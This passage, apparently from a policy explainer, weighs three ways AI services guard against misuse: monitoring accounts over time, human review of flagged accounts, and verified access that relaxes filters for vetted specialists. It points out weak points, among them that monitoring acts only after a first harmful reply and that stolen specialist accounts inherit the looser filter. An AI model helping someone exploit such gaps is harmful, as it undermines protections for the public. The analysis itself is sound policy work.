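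In a separate report, GAO notes that commercial developers say they monitor how people use their models, and that one restricts users who break its policies. Someone or something must still interpret the requests, but the decision to restrict a user can draw on months of activity and doesn't have to be made while the user waits. Because that decision often comes after the user has received an answer, monitoring is better at stopping continued misuse than at preventing the first harmful reply.

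Human review is also expensive. If a service has 100 million accounts and flags 0.1% of them each month, reviewers have 100,000 accounts to check. At ten minutes each, that takes about 16,700 hours, the work of roughly 100 full-time employees. The reviewers also read private conversations, most of them probably innocent. Automating the review would save most of the labour but bring back the errors of semantic filters.

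Verified access deals with the opposite problem, in which filters wrongly block specialists. If a security team asked 200 harmless questions resembling attacks each day, Google's selected probe would flag about 13 of them. If the service confirms who the team members are and what work they do, it can relax the filter for them and keep it strict for everyone else.

Someone has to check those identities and jobs, and keep checking as people change employers. Students, independent researchers and people in countries where documents are hard to verify may not qualify, even if their questions are the same as those of people who do. Verification is also a poor predictor of what a person will do later. A specialist who turns dishonest, or someone who steals a specialist's account, still gets the relaxed filter.
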